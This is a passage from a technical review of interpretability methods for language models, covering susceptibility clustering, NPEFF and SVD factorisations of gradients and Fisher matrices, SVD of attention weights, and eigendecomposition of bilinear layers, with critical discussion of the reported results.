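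To find the groups, they link each token to its 45 nearest neighbours in the table. They pick a random token and rank the others by how often a random walk along the links would reach them if it kept returning to that token. They cut the ranking at the point that gives the group the lowest conductance, roughly the share of its links that lead outside it. After each attempt, they exclude the tokens they have dealt with and start again from another. Researchers had earlier taken a similar approach, grouping tokens by their gradients.

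The procedure found 510 groups, which average 976 members and together hold roughly 500,000 of the 780,000 tokens. Many groups contain only one use of a token. For example, asterisks for multiplication and asterisks for italics are in different groups, as are opening and closing quotation marks. Other groups contain different tokens with the same use, such as "will", "must" and "should" after a subject, or the names of months and seasons. A language model labelled the groups, and Gordon and colleagues reviewed the labels. In most of a random sample of 30 groups, a single theme described more than 90% of the members.

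They also compared the groups with the features of sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rebuild a model's internal vectors from a few entries in a large dictionary. For 259 of the 510 groups (50.8%), they found a feature that was unusually active on at least 80% of the sampled tokens. Almost all these features were active on fewer than 5% of tokens from other groups. This is useful evidence from a method that does not use susceptibilities, but a match is easier to find with 32,768 features in each of three layers. The autoencoders were also trained on a different model, Pythia-70M.

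To test whether the sampling method matters, Gordon and colleagues also replaced the drift towards low loss with random noise around the trained weights. The largest component's share rose from 71% to 87%, the number of groups fell to 288, and opening and closing quotation marks no longer formed separate groups. Much of the uniform component therefore appears even when the sampling ignores the loss, but many of the finer distinctions depend on the sampling staying near weights that predict well.

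The groups have no natural order of importance, and each token belongs to at most one, even if it follows its context for several reasons. The number of groups also depends on the procedure. The same procedure found 510 groups in the smallest model but only 241 to 358 in Pythia models with 31 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The larger models are unlikely to have learned fewer patterns, and most of the original 510 groups were still far more tightly clustered than random sets of tokens when measured with the larger models' susceptibilities. Gordon and colleagues suggest that sampling is harder in larger models, that distances become noisier with more columns, and that responses to more modes may blur the boundaries between groups.

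## Factors found in per-example gradients

Estimating a susceptibility takes hundreds of sampled settings of the weights. A gradient gives similar information about a single prediction and needs only one backward pass through the network. Researchers have grouped and decomposed gradients to find which predictions depend on the same weights. The best-tested method, non-negative per-example Fisher factorisation (NPEFF), finds components that people can usually name. Changing the weights along one of these components changes the model's predictions on the matching examples far more than on others. An SVD of gradients does much worse on that test, partly because its components must be orthogonal and partly because the test suits NPEFF.

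### What a gradient records

Suppose a model assigns some log probability to "Paris" after "The capital of France is". The gradient g of that log probability is a list with one number per weight, which is the rate at which the log probability rises as the weight increases. If the weights change by small amounts, collected in a list δ, then

change in log probability ≈ g · δ.

The further a weight's entry in a prediction's gradient is from zero, the more a small change to that weight affects the prediction. If two predictions have gradients that point in similar directions, the same small changes would help or harm both, which suggests that the model produces them by similar means. A table of these gradients, with a row for each example and a column for each weight, is therefore a behaviour matrix whose entries are responses to changes in the network instead of the text.

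Gradients describe only the effects of small changes to the weights. When a model gives a token a probability close to 1, no small change moves the token's log probability much, so every entry of the gradient is close to zero even though the prediction may depend on many weights. Researchers therefore usually scale each gradient to length 1 and compare only directions.

### One mechanism per example

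In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), Michaud, Liu and colleagues proposed that language models learn many separate skills, and used gradients to look for them. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted with a probability above 90%, leaving out many that it could have copied from earlier in the text. They measured the angle between each pair of tokens' gradients and applied spectral clustering, which computes eigenvectors of a matrix based on these angles, uses them as coordinates, and groups tokens that lie close together.

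Many of the 400 clusters had a clear theme. Most contained a single repeated token, usually predicted for a consistent reason, but one collected tokens that continue a numerical sequence, even though the numbers differed. Michaud and colleagues also tried the method on a small network they had trained on 500 artificial tasks, so they knew the correct groups. Gradients from the same task were more alike on average than gradients from different tasks, but the cluster sizes did not match the known frequencies of the tasks.

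Clustering assigns each example to a single group, so it assumes that one mechanism produces each prediction. Michaud and colleagues call this assumption likely unrealistic, and their own data are evidence against it. If a token depended on one skill, its loss should drop once, at the model size where that skill appears, but for most tokens the loss fell at several sizes. Marks and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, found a similar problem when they traced the internal features behind two clusters that each looked like one mechanism. In a cluster of sequences, the model used both general features for counting upwards and narrow ones that recognise patterns such as an "A3" earlier in the text followed by another "A".

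### From a gradient to a Fisher matrix

A gradient also describes only one token's log probability. It combines the influences on all the other tokens into one total, so it cannot show that different mechanisms favour different alternatives.

Matena and Raffel (2023) address both problems in *Uncovering Language Model Processing Strategies with Non-Negative Per-Example Fisher Factorization*. Their method, NPEFF, allows several factors per example and replaces the gradient with a Fisher matrix, which covers the whole prediction. The results below come from the revised version published in 2026.

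Let g_y be the gradient of the log probability of a possible output y after the text x. The Fisher matrix for x is

F(x) = Σ p(y|x) g_y g_yᵀ, summed over all y.

Each product g_y g_yᵀ is a square table with one row and one column for every weight in the model. The Fisher matrix is the average of these tables over the possible outputs y, with each table counted in proportion to the probability the model gives that output. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (Martens, 2014) defines it as the covariance of the gradients when outputs are drawn from the model's distribution. There is no need to subtract a mean, because the probabilities always add up to 1, which makes the average gradient zero.

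This also explains the link to KL divergence. When the weights change by δ, the log probability of y changes by about g_y · δ. These changes average to zero, so the divergence between the old and new predictions has no linear term, and for small changes

KL divergence ≈ ½ δᵀF(x)δ = ½ Σ p(y|x)(g_y · δ)².

The divergence is half the average squared change in log probability. For example, if every log probability moves up or down by 0.1, the divergence is about 0.005. The Fisher matrix therefore measures how much any small change to the weights changes the model's whole prediction.

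Computing the matrix is slow. On Yahoo questions with ten possible topics, Matena and Raffel needed about 3.5 seconds per example, or 97 hours for all 100,000 on a single graphics processor, compared with 11 hours for gradients alone. They therefore also tested a faster variant, G-NPEFF, which uses only the gradient of the most likely output. Some training algorithms take a similar shortcut and use only the gradient of the correct answer. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig argue in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (2019) that this generally fails to capture the curvature that the true Fisher matrix captures. When there are only two possible outputs, however, the two outputs' gradients point in exactly opposite directions, so after scaling, NPEFF and G-NPEFF start from the same matrices.

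### How NPEFF fits its components

Matena and Raffel mainly test their method on SmolLM2-360M, an open language model with 360 million weights. A single Fisher matrix for this model would have more than 100 quadrillion entries, so they instead store a few gradients per example and use a random projection to compress each gradient to 8,192 or 16,192 numbers. The projection approximately preserves dot products, which are all the method needs.

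NPEFF approximates every example's Fisher matrix as a weighted sum of components:

F(xᵢ) ≈ Wᵢ₁h₁h₁ᵀ + Wᵢ₂h₂h₂ᵀ + …, with every Wᵢⱼ at least zero.

The vector hⱼ contains the loadings of component j and is a direction in weight space. Wᵢⱼ is the component's score for example i. The program first scales every Fisher matrix to the same size so that a few unusually sensitive examples do not dominate. It then searches for the scores and loadings that minimise the total squared error over all examples.

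The program starts from random values and alternates between updating the scores and the loadings. It multiplies each score by the ratio of the example's actual sensitivity to changes along hⱼ to the sensitivity implied by the current approximation. The ratio cannot be negative, so the score can't become negative. To update the loadings, the program takes a small step in the direction that reduces the error. A score that reaches zero stays at zero, so the program updates only the loadings for the first 1,000 steps and then updates both for another 3,000. It is not guaranteed to find the best solution.

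### Themes and their limits

Matena and Raffel applied NPEFF to four tasks: classifying film reviews by sentiment (SST2), classifying questions by topic (Yahoo Answers Topics), classifying user requests by intent, with 151 possible intents (CLINC150), and answering trivia questions (TriviaQA). They fitted 512 components for SST2 and CLINC150 and 2,048 for the other two.

People looked at groups of five examples from Yahoo Answers Topics and TriviaQA. Half the groups contained a component's highest-scoring examples, and the other half contained random examples. People found a theme in 78% of the component groups on Yahoo and 90% on TriviaQA, compared with 3% and 1% of the random groups. The examples for one component were questions about losing weight quickly, and those for another were questions about the year a famous person died. The study covered 50 components per task, so the 78% figure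 has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

Random groups are an easy baseline to beat, because a program that sorted questions by their wording, without using a language model, would also find themes such as "In which year did". The study did not include SVD components, so it gives no evidence that NPEFF components are easier to name than SVD components.

Matena and Raffel tested two components more strictly by editing the examples. One SST2 component seemed to represent praise for a named person's work on a film. When they had another language model rewrite its top 128 examples as negative reviews, the average score fell from 0.192 to 0.014. Removing the names instead lowered it to 0.094. Praise and names therefore both affect the score, as the description suggests. But several new reviews that Matena and Raffel wrote praising actors and directors by name scored exactly zero,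 so the description is too broad to predict which new reviews will activate the component.

A Yahoo component for questions such as "What is your favorite Coldplay song?" depended more on the word "favorite" than on whether the person liked the thing in question. Changing "favorite" to "least favorite" lowered its average score from 0.259 to 0.196, but replacing it with "preferred" lowered the score to 0.109. This is reasonable in a task about topics, because a question about someone's least favourite song is still about music.

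### Changing the weights along a component

To test whether the model depends on these directions, Matena and Raffel changed its weights along them. They took a component's loadings, removed most of the overlap with other components, and reconstructed the full-size direction from the compressed one, assuming that most entries of the full-size direction are zero. They then moved the weights a fixed distance along this direction and measured the KL divergence between the old and new predictions. The table gives the average divergence for a component's top 16 examples divided by the average for random examples.

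| Method | SST2 | Yahoo Answers Topics | CLINC150 | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPEFF | 16.5 | 22.0 | 12.5 | 45.1 |
| G-NPEFF | 16.9 | 25.5 | 15.5 | 51.1 |
| Gradient clustering | 3.79 | 14.2 | 10.4 | 33.0 |
| SVD of gradients | 5.55 | 4.48 | 2.34 | 3.95 |

On TriviaQA, changing the weights along an NPEFF component altered the model's outputs on the component's top examples 45.1 times as much as on random examples, compared with 3.95 times for SVD. Greater sensitivity to weight changes in general does not explain NPEFF's result, because the Fisher matrices of its top examples were slightly smaller than average.

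Some of NPEFF's advantage is expected, because an example usually scores highly on a component when its Fisher matrix is sensitive to changes along that component, and the KL formula predicts that such examples will change most. But the formula holds only for small changes, and the reconstructed direction could have been wrong, so the experiment is still good evidence that the fitted directions exist in the real network and affect some predictions much more than others. It does not show that a component's name predicts which new examples will change, because the top examples were all used to fit the components. Someone could test that by comparing new questions about the year of a person's death with similar questions about the year of birth.

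The same test puts SVD at a disadvantage. SVD's leading component is the direction with the largest sum of squared changes in log probability over all examples. A factor that affects nearly every prediction, such as a preference for common words, would have a ratio near 1 even if it were the most important influence on the model. Matena and Raffel also chose 128 components at random for most of these tests. On Yahoo and TriviaQA, nearly all the SVD components in such a sample would rank below the top hundred. The low ratios are therefore evidence that a typical SVD component is unselective, but they are weak evidence about the leading ones.

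G-NPEFF has a higher ratio than NPEFF on all four tasks. Matena and Raffel suggest that the gradient of the most likely output mainly reveals dominant factors, and that disrupting these causes the most damage. This may be true, but the differences are small. On SST2, which has two labels, both methods decompose the same matrices, so the gap between 16.5 and 16.9 is not evidence of a difference between the methods. On CLINC150, five random starts of NPEFF gave ratios from 9.4 to 21.6, a range that includes G-NPEFF's 15.5. With another model, GPT-2 Medium, NPEFF had the higher ratio on Yahoo, 34.4 against 30.6.

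KL divergence measures the size of a change but not its direction, so a high ratio does not show whether the change strengthened a factor, weakened it or caused errors. In *Gradient Atoms*, Rosser (2026) measured the model's writing instead. He fine-tuned Gemma-3 4B on 5,000 instruction-response pairs and split the gradients into 500 sparse components, so that each example's gradient used only a few. Moving the weights along one component raised the share of answers with bulleted lists from 33% to 94%, and moving them the other way lowered it to zero.

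The increase in list writing is the more convincing result, because random damage could stop a model from writing lists but is unlikely to make it write more of them. However, the effect was not selective, since only about 60 of the 100 test questions invited a list and most of the roughly 40 neutral ones must have received one too. Rosser selected five components to test and does not report a comparison with random directions. For a component linked to asking for missing input, the most successful change raised that behaviour only from 50% to 55%, while the opposite change eliminated it and made the model reply "Okay."

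### Why SVD can mix two factors

SVD has a more basic problem when factors overlap. Suppose a model has two weights. Half the examples depend on factor A and have the gradient (4, 1), and the other half depend on factor B and have the gradient (1, 4). The factors are equally strong, and each involves both weights.

For one example of each kind, XᵀX has the rows (17, 8) and (8, 17). Its eigenvectors are (1, 1) and (1, −1), with eigenvalues 25 and 9. The SVD therefore gives these components:

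| Component | Share of squared size | Score when A acts | Score when B acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both weights together | 74% | 3.54 | 3.54 |
| Weight 1 against weight 2 | 26% | 2.12 | −2.12 |

Neither component is A or B. The larger one has the same score in every example, so its "top examples" would be arbitrary. Moving the weights along either component changes both kinds of example by the same amount, a ratio of 1. A step of length 1 along (4, −1), which is perpendicular to B's gradient, would change the log probability for A by about 3.64 and leave B's unchanged. That direction is easy to calculate once A and B are known, but the SVD does not provide it.

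SVD fails here because its components must be at right angles, and A and B are not. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025) argues that mechanisms normally overlap in real networks. A network with n weights has room for only n perpendicular directions, so it could have at most n mechanisms if they could not overlap. The paper's method decomposes gradients without requiring right angles. It recovered the known mechanisms of several toy networks almost perfectly, including networks whose mechanisms shared weights.

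Positive and negative contributions to a score can also cancel. If A and B both act in one example, its gradient is (5, 5), and its score on the contrast between the weights is zero. An example in which neither factor acts also scores zero, so the score cannot distinguish the two cases.

Equal strength makes the directions unstable as well. If the gradients are (40, 0) and (0, 40), the singular values are equal, so SVD can return the correct directions or any rotation of them. If the gradients overlap slightly, as with (40, 1) and (1, 40), the SVD has a unique answer again, but its directions are 45 degrees from the original axes and mix the two factors equally. If A were twice as strong, with the gradient (80, 1), the directions would be within 3 degrees of both factors. SVD is therefore most reliable when factors barely overlap and differ clearly in strength. Gradual decay in the singular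 values, like that in Golowich and colleagues' tables, suggests that neighbouring components may be mixtures.

NPEFF avoids the rotation in this example. The Fisher matrix for A is proportional to the matrix with rows (16, 4) and (4, 1). Components with non-negative scores can add up to this matrix only if every component with a positive score points along A. The same is true for B, so the only exact solution with two components is the two factors. As with SVD, each component's sign remains arbitrary.

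NPEFF can still misrepresent examples that combine factors. With two possible outputs, an example with the gradient (5, 5) has a Fisher matrix proportional to a table with 25 in every position. Adding the tables for A and B gives the rows (17, 8) and (8, 17), and no weighting of the two can reproduce more than 89% of the true table's squared size. If the factors did not overlap, the limit would be 50%. NPEFF can reduce the error by adding a component for A and B together, even if the model simply adds their effects. This problem matters less when there are many outputs and the factors favour different ones. If A and B affect the logits of two different tokens, each with a probability of 10%, their separate tables have a weight of 0.09 in the Fisher matrix, and the mixed terms have a weight of 0.01 in size.

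### Components tied to labels

Matena and Raffel also tested whether a method can separate several factors behind one prediction. They call a component tuned to predictions if the model gives the same answer to all 16 of the component's top examples, and tuned to labels if all 16 have the same correct answer. Their strongest evidence for separate factors is a component tuned to labels but not to predictions. Such a component seems to carry information about the right answer that other influences sometimes override.

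In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of components tuned to predictions, and the second is the percentage tuned to labels but not to predictions.

| Method | SST2 | Yahoo Answers Topics | CLINC150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPEFF | 69.1 / 15.0 | 35.7 / 1.9 | 22.9 / 20.5 |
| G-NPEFF | 69.5 / 14.6 | 94.7 / 0.34 | 87.1 / 1.8 |
| Gradient clustering | 100.0 / 0.0 | 99.9 / 0.0 | 96.9 / 0.0 |
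| Sparse autoencoder | 10.2 / 0.98 | 6.3 / 1.0 | 3.5 / 6.3 |
| SVD of gradients | 19.9 / 1.4 | 1.1 / 0.0 | 9.4 / 0.2 |

The results support using the full Fisher matrix when there are many possible answers. On a task with 151 intents, NPEFF found label-only components about 11 times as often as G-NPEFF, whose components mostly followed the model's chosen answer. NPEFF was therefore better at finding factors that don't show in the model's most likely answer, although G-NPEFF had a slightly higher perturbation ratio on the same task.

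However, the test is a narrow measure of quality. A factor that occurs with several different labels fails it, even if the model depends heavily on that factor. People found themes in 78% of NPEFF's Yahoo components, but under 2% were tuned to labels but not to predictions. The test also works only if the model makes mistakes, because the labels and predictions of a model that is always correct are identical. SmolLM2-360M gets only 63.8% of SST2 reviews right without worked examples in the prompt, which leaves plenty of room for such components. SST2 also contains many overlapping fragments of the same sentence, which makes it easier for a component's top examples to share a label. SVD's low percentages therefore show that its components rarely line up with the labels, but they may still match other factors.

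Matena and Raffel also used the label-tuned components to build a classifier for SST2. It adds up the scores of components whose top examples mostly have positive labels, does the same for components whose top examples are mostly negative, and picks the label with the larger total. Its accuracy is 88.7%, close to the model's 91.6% with six worked examples in the prompt, and the classifier and the prompted model agree on 89.0% of reviews. Matena and Raffel conclude that the worked examples mainly help the model use abilities it already has.

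The classifier shows that the model's gradients contain much of the information needed for the task. But Matena and Raffel used the correct labels of thousands of reviews to decide which components count towards which label, so a good result does not mean that the model reweights the same components when its prompt contains worked examples. Two classifiers with these accuracies would agree on about 82% of reviews if their mistakes were unrelated, and they may agree more often because some reviews are hard for both.

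### How the number of components changes them

No small set of NPEFF components dominates, even on SST2, a task with two labels. Matena and Raffel's results imply that, on held-out SST2 reviews, 32 components reproduce 46% of the squared size of the Fisher matrices, 512 reproduce 60% and 2,048 reproduce 64%. For CLINC150, the same numbers of components reproduce 37%, 54% and 61%.

Broad components tend to split into narrower ones as the number of components grows. Matena and Raffel traced this by matching each component in a larger set to the one in a smaller set with the most similar scores. When a broad SST2 component was tuned to one prediction, on average 85.9% of its narrower matches were tuned to the same prediction. The average for CLINC150 was 47.1%, perhaps because some broad components covered several intents and only favoured one.

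Splitting can also cause an example to score zero on one component because another component already accounts for it. The component for "What is your favorite Coldplay song?" gives a score of zero to "What is your favorite song?", because other components specialise in questions that do not name a band. The model may still handle the two questions in much the same way, and with fewer components, one might have covered both.

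The components also vary between random starts, and on SST2 using more components makes them vary more. With 32 components, the scores of matched components had an average cosine similarity of 0.83 between starts, but with 512 it fell to 0.61. Their directions in weight space were more stable, with similarity falling from 0.93 to 0.85. Matena and Raffel suggest that a simple task has few major factors, so additional components capture minor, noisier ones. On CLINC150, which has 151 intents, the similarity of the scores fell only slightly, from 0.85 to 0.81.

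When the singular values are distinct, the first 32 components of an SVD are the same whether one keeps 32 or 512, and they do not depend on random starting values. The ranking is therefore reproducible, even when the components mix several factors. NPEFF can separate overlapping factors, but the researcher has to decide how finely to divide them.

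## Factors read from the weights

SVD and NPEFF both start from the gradients of a sample of examples, so a different sample could give different components. A trained model's weights do not change with its input, so a researcher can decompose a weight matrix without choosing any text. The components often have recognisable themes, and for one type of layer they describe the computation exactly, including how its inputs interact. But they are ranked by how strongly the matrix could amplify a signal, and some of the strongest directions have almost no effect on the behaviour researchers wanted to explain.

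### From singular vectors to words

A weight matrix M in a transformer turns one internal vector x into another. Its SVD splits this operation into separate steps:

Mx = σ₁(v₁·x)u₁ + σ₂(v₂·x)u₂ + …

A component's activity is the dot product v·x, which measures how far x points along the input direction v. The component adds the output direction u, multiplied by this activity and by σ, to the result. The model computes logits by taking the dot product of its final internal vector with every token's weight vector. To name a component, one can do the same with u and list the tokens with the highest values.

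In 2022, researchers tried this on GPT-2 Medium, a 24-layer model from OpenAI, and found a theme in most of the leading components they checked. One attention head had a component for words about fire. In a sentence that called for the word "fire", deleting that component from the weights lowered the word's probability more than deleting the head's other components did. Random matrices gave lists of tokens with no theme.

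Other researchers raised several objections. The SVD can mix components whose singular values are nearly equal, as it does with gradients. It also can't return more components than the rank of the matrix, and a model might store far more concepts than that. Latent semantic analysis finds themes in a plain table of word counts, so a list of related words is weak evidence that a model processes meaning in any interesting way. The lists also leave out the effects of all later layers, which may change or cancel what a component adds.

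### Which components a task depends on

A list of tokens doesn't show whether the model uses a component. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) tested this in *Beyond Components* using GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. Each head has a query-key matrix, which determines how much attention one position gives another, and an output-value matrix, which determines what the head then adds to the internal vector. Each layer also has a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately using two more matrices. Ahmad and colleagues computed the SVD of all these matrices and looked for the components the model needs for three tasks.

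In the name task, the model has to continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In the year task, it completes the end date of an event, which must be later than the start date. In the pronoun task, it continues sentences such as "So David is a really great friend, isn't" with "he" or "she".

For each task, they gave every component a mask, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies its singular value. They then adjusted the masks to keep the KL divergence from the original predictions low, while penalizing the sum of the masks. In the output-value and MLP matrices, they replaced whatever a mask removed with the same component's output on a matched prompt that has a different answer.

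| Task | Components removed | KL divergence | Accuracy, masked / full model | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 91.3% | 0.21 | 0.70 / 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Years | 95.2% | 0.23 | Not reported | 0.33 |
| Pronouns | 96.8% | 0.13 | 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.86 |

Exact match is presumably how often the masked and full models give the same answer. The masks preserve the pronoun task well and the name task moderately well. The year task is harder to judge because many end dates are correct, so the masked model's answer may differ from the full model's and still be right. We can't tell how often this happens without an accuracy figure.

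The small percentages still amount to many components, because GPT-2 Small has roughly 37,000 of them in these matrices. If the percentages are shares of that total, the name task needs about 3,200 components and the pronoun task about 1,200, even though both tasks consist of sentences built from a few templates.

The masks preserved the predictions much better than keeping the components with the largest singular values did. The pronoun task shows why a component's singular value is a poor measure of its importance. The leading output-value component of head 7 in layer 11 has a singular value of 22.07, and its output direction favours "herself", "her" and "She", so from the weights alone it looks like the most important component for the task. But its average activity is 0.755 when the sentence is about a man and 0.774 when it is about a woman, a difference of only about 0.4 after multiplying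 by the singular value. The leading component of head 9 in layer 10 also favours feminine words. Its singular value is only 9.15, but its average activity is −0.273 for men and 0.652 for women, a difference of about 8.5 after the same multiplication. Ahmad and colleagues' procedure gave the head in layer 10 a mask of 1 and the head in layer 11 a mask of almost zero.

A component whose mask is near zero can still affect the model's output. Here the matched prompt presumably has the opposite gender, so the program can replace the layer-11 component's output with a nearly identical one without affecting the result. The component may still raise the logits of feminine words in every sentence. The masks therefore identify what differs between the two kinds of prompt, much as subtracting column means from a behaviour matrix leaves only the differences between its rows.

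Ahmad and colleagues also replaced each gender component's activity with its average for the opposite gender and recorded the correct pronoun's logit minus the other pronoun's.

| Strength of the swap | Prompts for "he": logit difference | "He" answers that became "she" | Prompts for "she": logit difference | "She" answers that became "he" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No swap | 2.53 | – | 2.84 | – |
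| Natural | −1.10 | 83.5% | 1.01 | 4.7% |
| Doubled | −3.82 | 100% | −1.73 | 67% |
| Five times | −11.80 | 100% | −9.87 | 100% |

The paper describes the control as perfect, but that requires amplifying the components beyond their normal strength. The natural swap is more informative about the unmodified model. If these components carried all the information about gender, swapping them should turn a prompt for "he" into the equivalent of a prompt for "she", with a difference of about −2.84. The actual change covers 68% of that distance for "he" and 34% for "she". So the components affect the choice of pronoun, but other parts of the model must carry much of the information, especially for "she".

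Different components of a single head seem to have different functions. Earlier work identified head 6 in layer 9 as one that finds names and copies them. The largest component of its query-key matrix responds mainly to the first token of any text, 20 to 25 times as strongly as to later tokens. The seventh separates names from actions, with average scores of 3.52 and −4.44, and the twenty-eighth also responds to names, often more strongly at their first mention. Ahmad and colleagues support these labels with scores on the task's own sentences, which are too uniform to show whether the seventh component would separate names from actions in ordinary text.

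### When singular vectors should match features

Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal reason to expect singular vectors to correspond to separate functions. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, looked for one. By a feature they mean a direction in the model's internal vectors that represents some concept and plays a part in the computation. Suppose a head compares a query position with the vector r and a key position with the vector s. If Ω is its query-key matrix, the attention score before softmax is, up to a constant factor,

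rᵀΩs = σ₁(u₁·r)(v₁·s) + σ₂(u₂·r)(v₂·s) + …

Suppose the head should give a high score only when r contains feature a and s contains feature b. Training makes aᵀΩb large and keeps the scores of b with all other features small, so Ωb points roughly along a. For the same reason, Ωᵀa points roughly along b. Combining the two gives ΩᵀΩb ≈ αb for some number α, which is the equation for an eigenvector of ΩᵀΩ. The feature b is therefore approximately one of the v vectors, and a is the matching u vector.

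Franco and colleagues prove that the match is exact if the features are fixed and spread evenly in all directions, and the head needs only one pair. If the features are spread unevenly, the match is approximate as long as they don't overlap too much. Heads that need several pairs are harder to handle, because singular vectors are perpendicular and features need not be. For this case, Franco and colleagues hold the head's weights fixed, let the features vary, and prove that if overlap between features is penalised, the best arrangement makes them perpendicular.

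No theorem covers a head and its features changing together, so Franco and colleagues simulated that case. Their toy model is trained to store a list of features in a shorter vector and recover them, while a single attention head learns to respond to chosen pairs of features. In one run, the model stored 100 features in a vector of 50 numbers, and the head was trained to respond to 20 pairs. The target scores ranged from 26 for the most important pair to 7 for the least. By the end of training, all 40 features in those pairs matched singular vectors. In a smaller run, the pairs with the highest targets matched first. The singular vectors seemed to move towards the features, and then the features shifted to complete the match.

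This result held across changes in the number of features, the size of the head and the random starting point, but the setting makes alignment easier in some respects. The head always had at least as many dimensions as pairs. The targets in the large run were all different, which helps keep the singular values apart and so stops the SVD from mixing the pairs. The head's features also became perpendicular to the rest, which leaves only about ten dimensions for the other 60 features. A toy model with one head can set dimensions aside like this, but the 144 heads of GPT-2 Small share an internal vector of 768 numbers and may need many different features.

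The features of a real model are unknown, so nobody can check directly whether singular vectors match them. Franco and colleagues instead test a consequence of the match. If it holds, and a token has only a few of the features that a head responds to, then a few terms of the sum above should account for most of a high attention score. They report finding this in GPT-2 and Pythia. The result supports their account but is weaker evidence than the simulation, because a few terms could also dominate if a few singular values were much larger than the rest.

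### A layer that multiplies its inputs

The SVD of an MLP's matrices leaves out the step at which inputs interact. A standard MLP multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a nonlinear activation function to each resulting number, and multiplies the results by another matrix. The activation function makes the effect of one input depend on the others, but it isn't part of either matrix.

A bilinear layer has no such curve. Each of its hidden units computes two weighted sums of the input and multiplies them together. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, show that an eigendecomposition describes such a layer completely. If hidden unit a has the weight vectors wₐ and vₐ, its value is

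(wₐ·x)(vₐ·x) = xᵀ(wₐvₐᵀ)x.

Now choose one output, such as the score for a particular digit, and let pₐ be the weight of hidden unit a in that output. Adding up all the hidden units gives xᵀQx, where Q is the sum of the tables pₐwₐvₐᵀ. This is a quadratic form, a weighted sum of products of pairs of inputs. The entry of Q in row i and column j is the weight on xᵢxⱼ. Since xᵢxⱼ equals xⱼxᵢ, only the total of the two matching entries affects the output, and one can replace both with their average. Q is then symmetric, so it has perpendicular eigenvectors q with real eigenvalues λ, and

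output = λ₁(q₁·x)² + λ₂(q₂·x)² + …

Each term depends on the input's component along only one eigenvector. The term raises the output if its eigenvalue is positive and lowers it if the eigenvalue is negative.

The simplest interaction is a layer that computes x₁ times x₂. It needs one hidden unit, with w = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1). After averaging, Q has the rows (0, ½) and (½, 0). Its eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue +½, and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalue −½. The formula becomes

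x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)².

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Term for the sum | Term for the difference | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | ¼ | −¼ | 0 |
| (0, 1) | ¼ | −¼ | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Neither input has any effect alone, but together they produce an output of 1. A linear function that gave 0 for both (1, 0) and (0, 1) would have to give 0 for (1, 1). The eigendecomposition captures this interaction exactly only if it keeps both terms. Without the term for the difference, the output would be ¼ for (1, 0) and (0, 1), 1 for (1, 1), and 0 for (0, 0).

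The components also differ from the factors a person would name. A person would say the layer checks x₁ and x₂ and combines the results, but the eigenvectors are the sum and difference of x₁ and x₂. Any single hidden unit whose two weight vectors are perpendicular gives a pair of eigenvalues of equal size and opposite sign, and its eigenvectors are the sum and difference of the two weight vectors, scaled to equal length.

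### Images and language

Pearce and colleagues trained small image classifiers with one bilinear layer and computed the eigenvectors for each class. For each digit, only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues were of noticeable size. For the digit 5, the two largest positive components respond to the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different positions, and the next two respond to the lower part. Negative components mostly respond to shapes a 5 does not have, such as an upward curve at the top right.

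In photographs of clothing, the leading eigenvectors respond to edges, such as the gap between trouser legs. Squaring helps them detect an edge whichever side is brighter. For example, if a component contrasts two neighbouring pixels, as (1, −1) does, its square is large when one is bright and the other dark, and zero when they are equally bright.

Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. This is a better test than explained variance, because it uses real images and measures what the network does. Pearce and colleagues also trained models of the same size separately and found that their leading eigenvectors were similar, with an average cosine similarity between 0.8 and 0.9. The eigenvectors could also reveal overfitting, since some were concentrated on isolated pixels near the edge of the picture when the training images had no noise, and they looked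 more like digits once noise was added.

Pearce and colleagues also ran a test in which they knew the correct answer in advance. They trained a network to accept an image if it resembled either a particular picture of a 1 or the negative of that picture. The eigendecomposition gave one large positive eigenvalue, and its eigenvector matched the target picture. A single component can detect both the picture and its negative because its square is large for a strong match with either. Few tasks suit a quadratic form this well, so the test shows that the method can recover a rule of this kind, but not how often trained networks contain one.

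For language models, Pearce and colleagues combined the weights with features from sparse autoencoders. They found a small circuit that reverses the sentiment of the predicted next word when the current token is "not". This is an interaction, because the effect of "not" depends on the sentiment of the words around it. They also report that a few eigenvectors approximate many of the output features well. However, the analysis does not rely on the weights alone, because training a sparse autoencoder requires a large amount of text.

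### Where the exact description ends

The bilinear formula is exact only for a single layer. If one bilinear layer feeds another, the output contains products of four inputs, and a matrix can represent only products of two. Attention adds a softmax, and rescaling the transformer's internal vectors between layers adds a division. Adding up the eigenvectors of all the layers therefore doesn't give an exact description of the whole model.

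Most current language models don't have bilinear layers. Many use SwiGLU, which also multiplies two weighted sums but first passes one of them through an activation function. In Pearce and colleagues' comparison, bilinear layers reached the same loss for the same training time and a slightly higher loss for the same amount of data. A developer could therefore use them in a new model with little effect on performance, but for existing models without them, a quadratic form is at best an approximation.

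Even for one bilinear layer, the eigenvalues do not show which components real inputs use. Suppose that a layer multiplies x₁ by x₂, and that the two are always equal in practice. The term for their difference is then always zero, although its eigenvalue is as large in magnitude as the one for their sum. On such inputs, the layer gives the same output as one that squares x₁. Ranking the components by use therefore requires data on how the inputs vary. Feucht warns about the same problem for the SVD, and Ahmad and colleagues' feminine component in layer 11 is a real example of it.

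### Components that overlap and switch off

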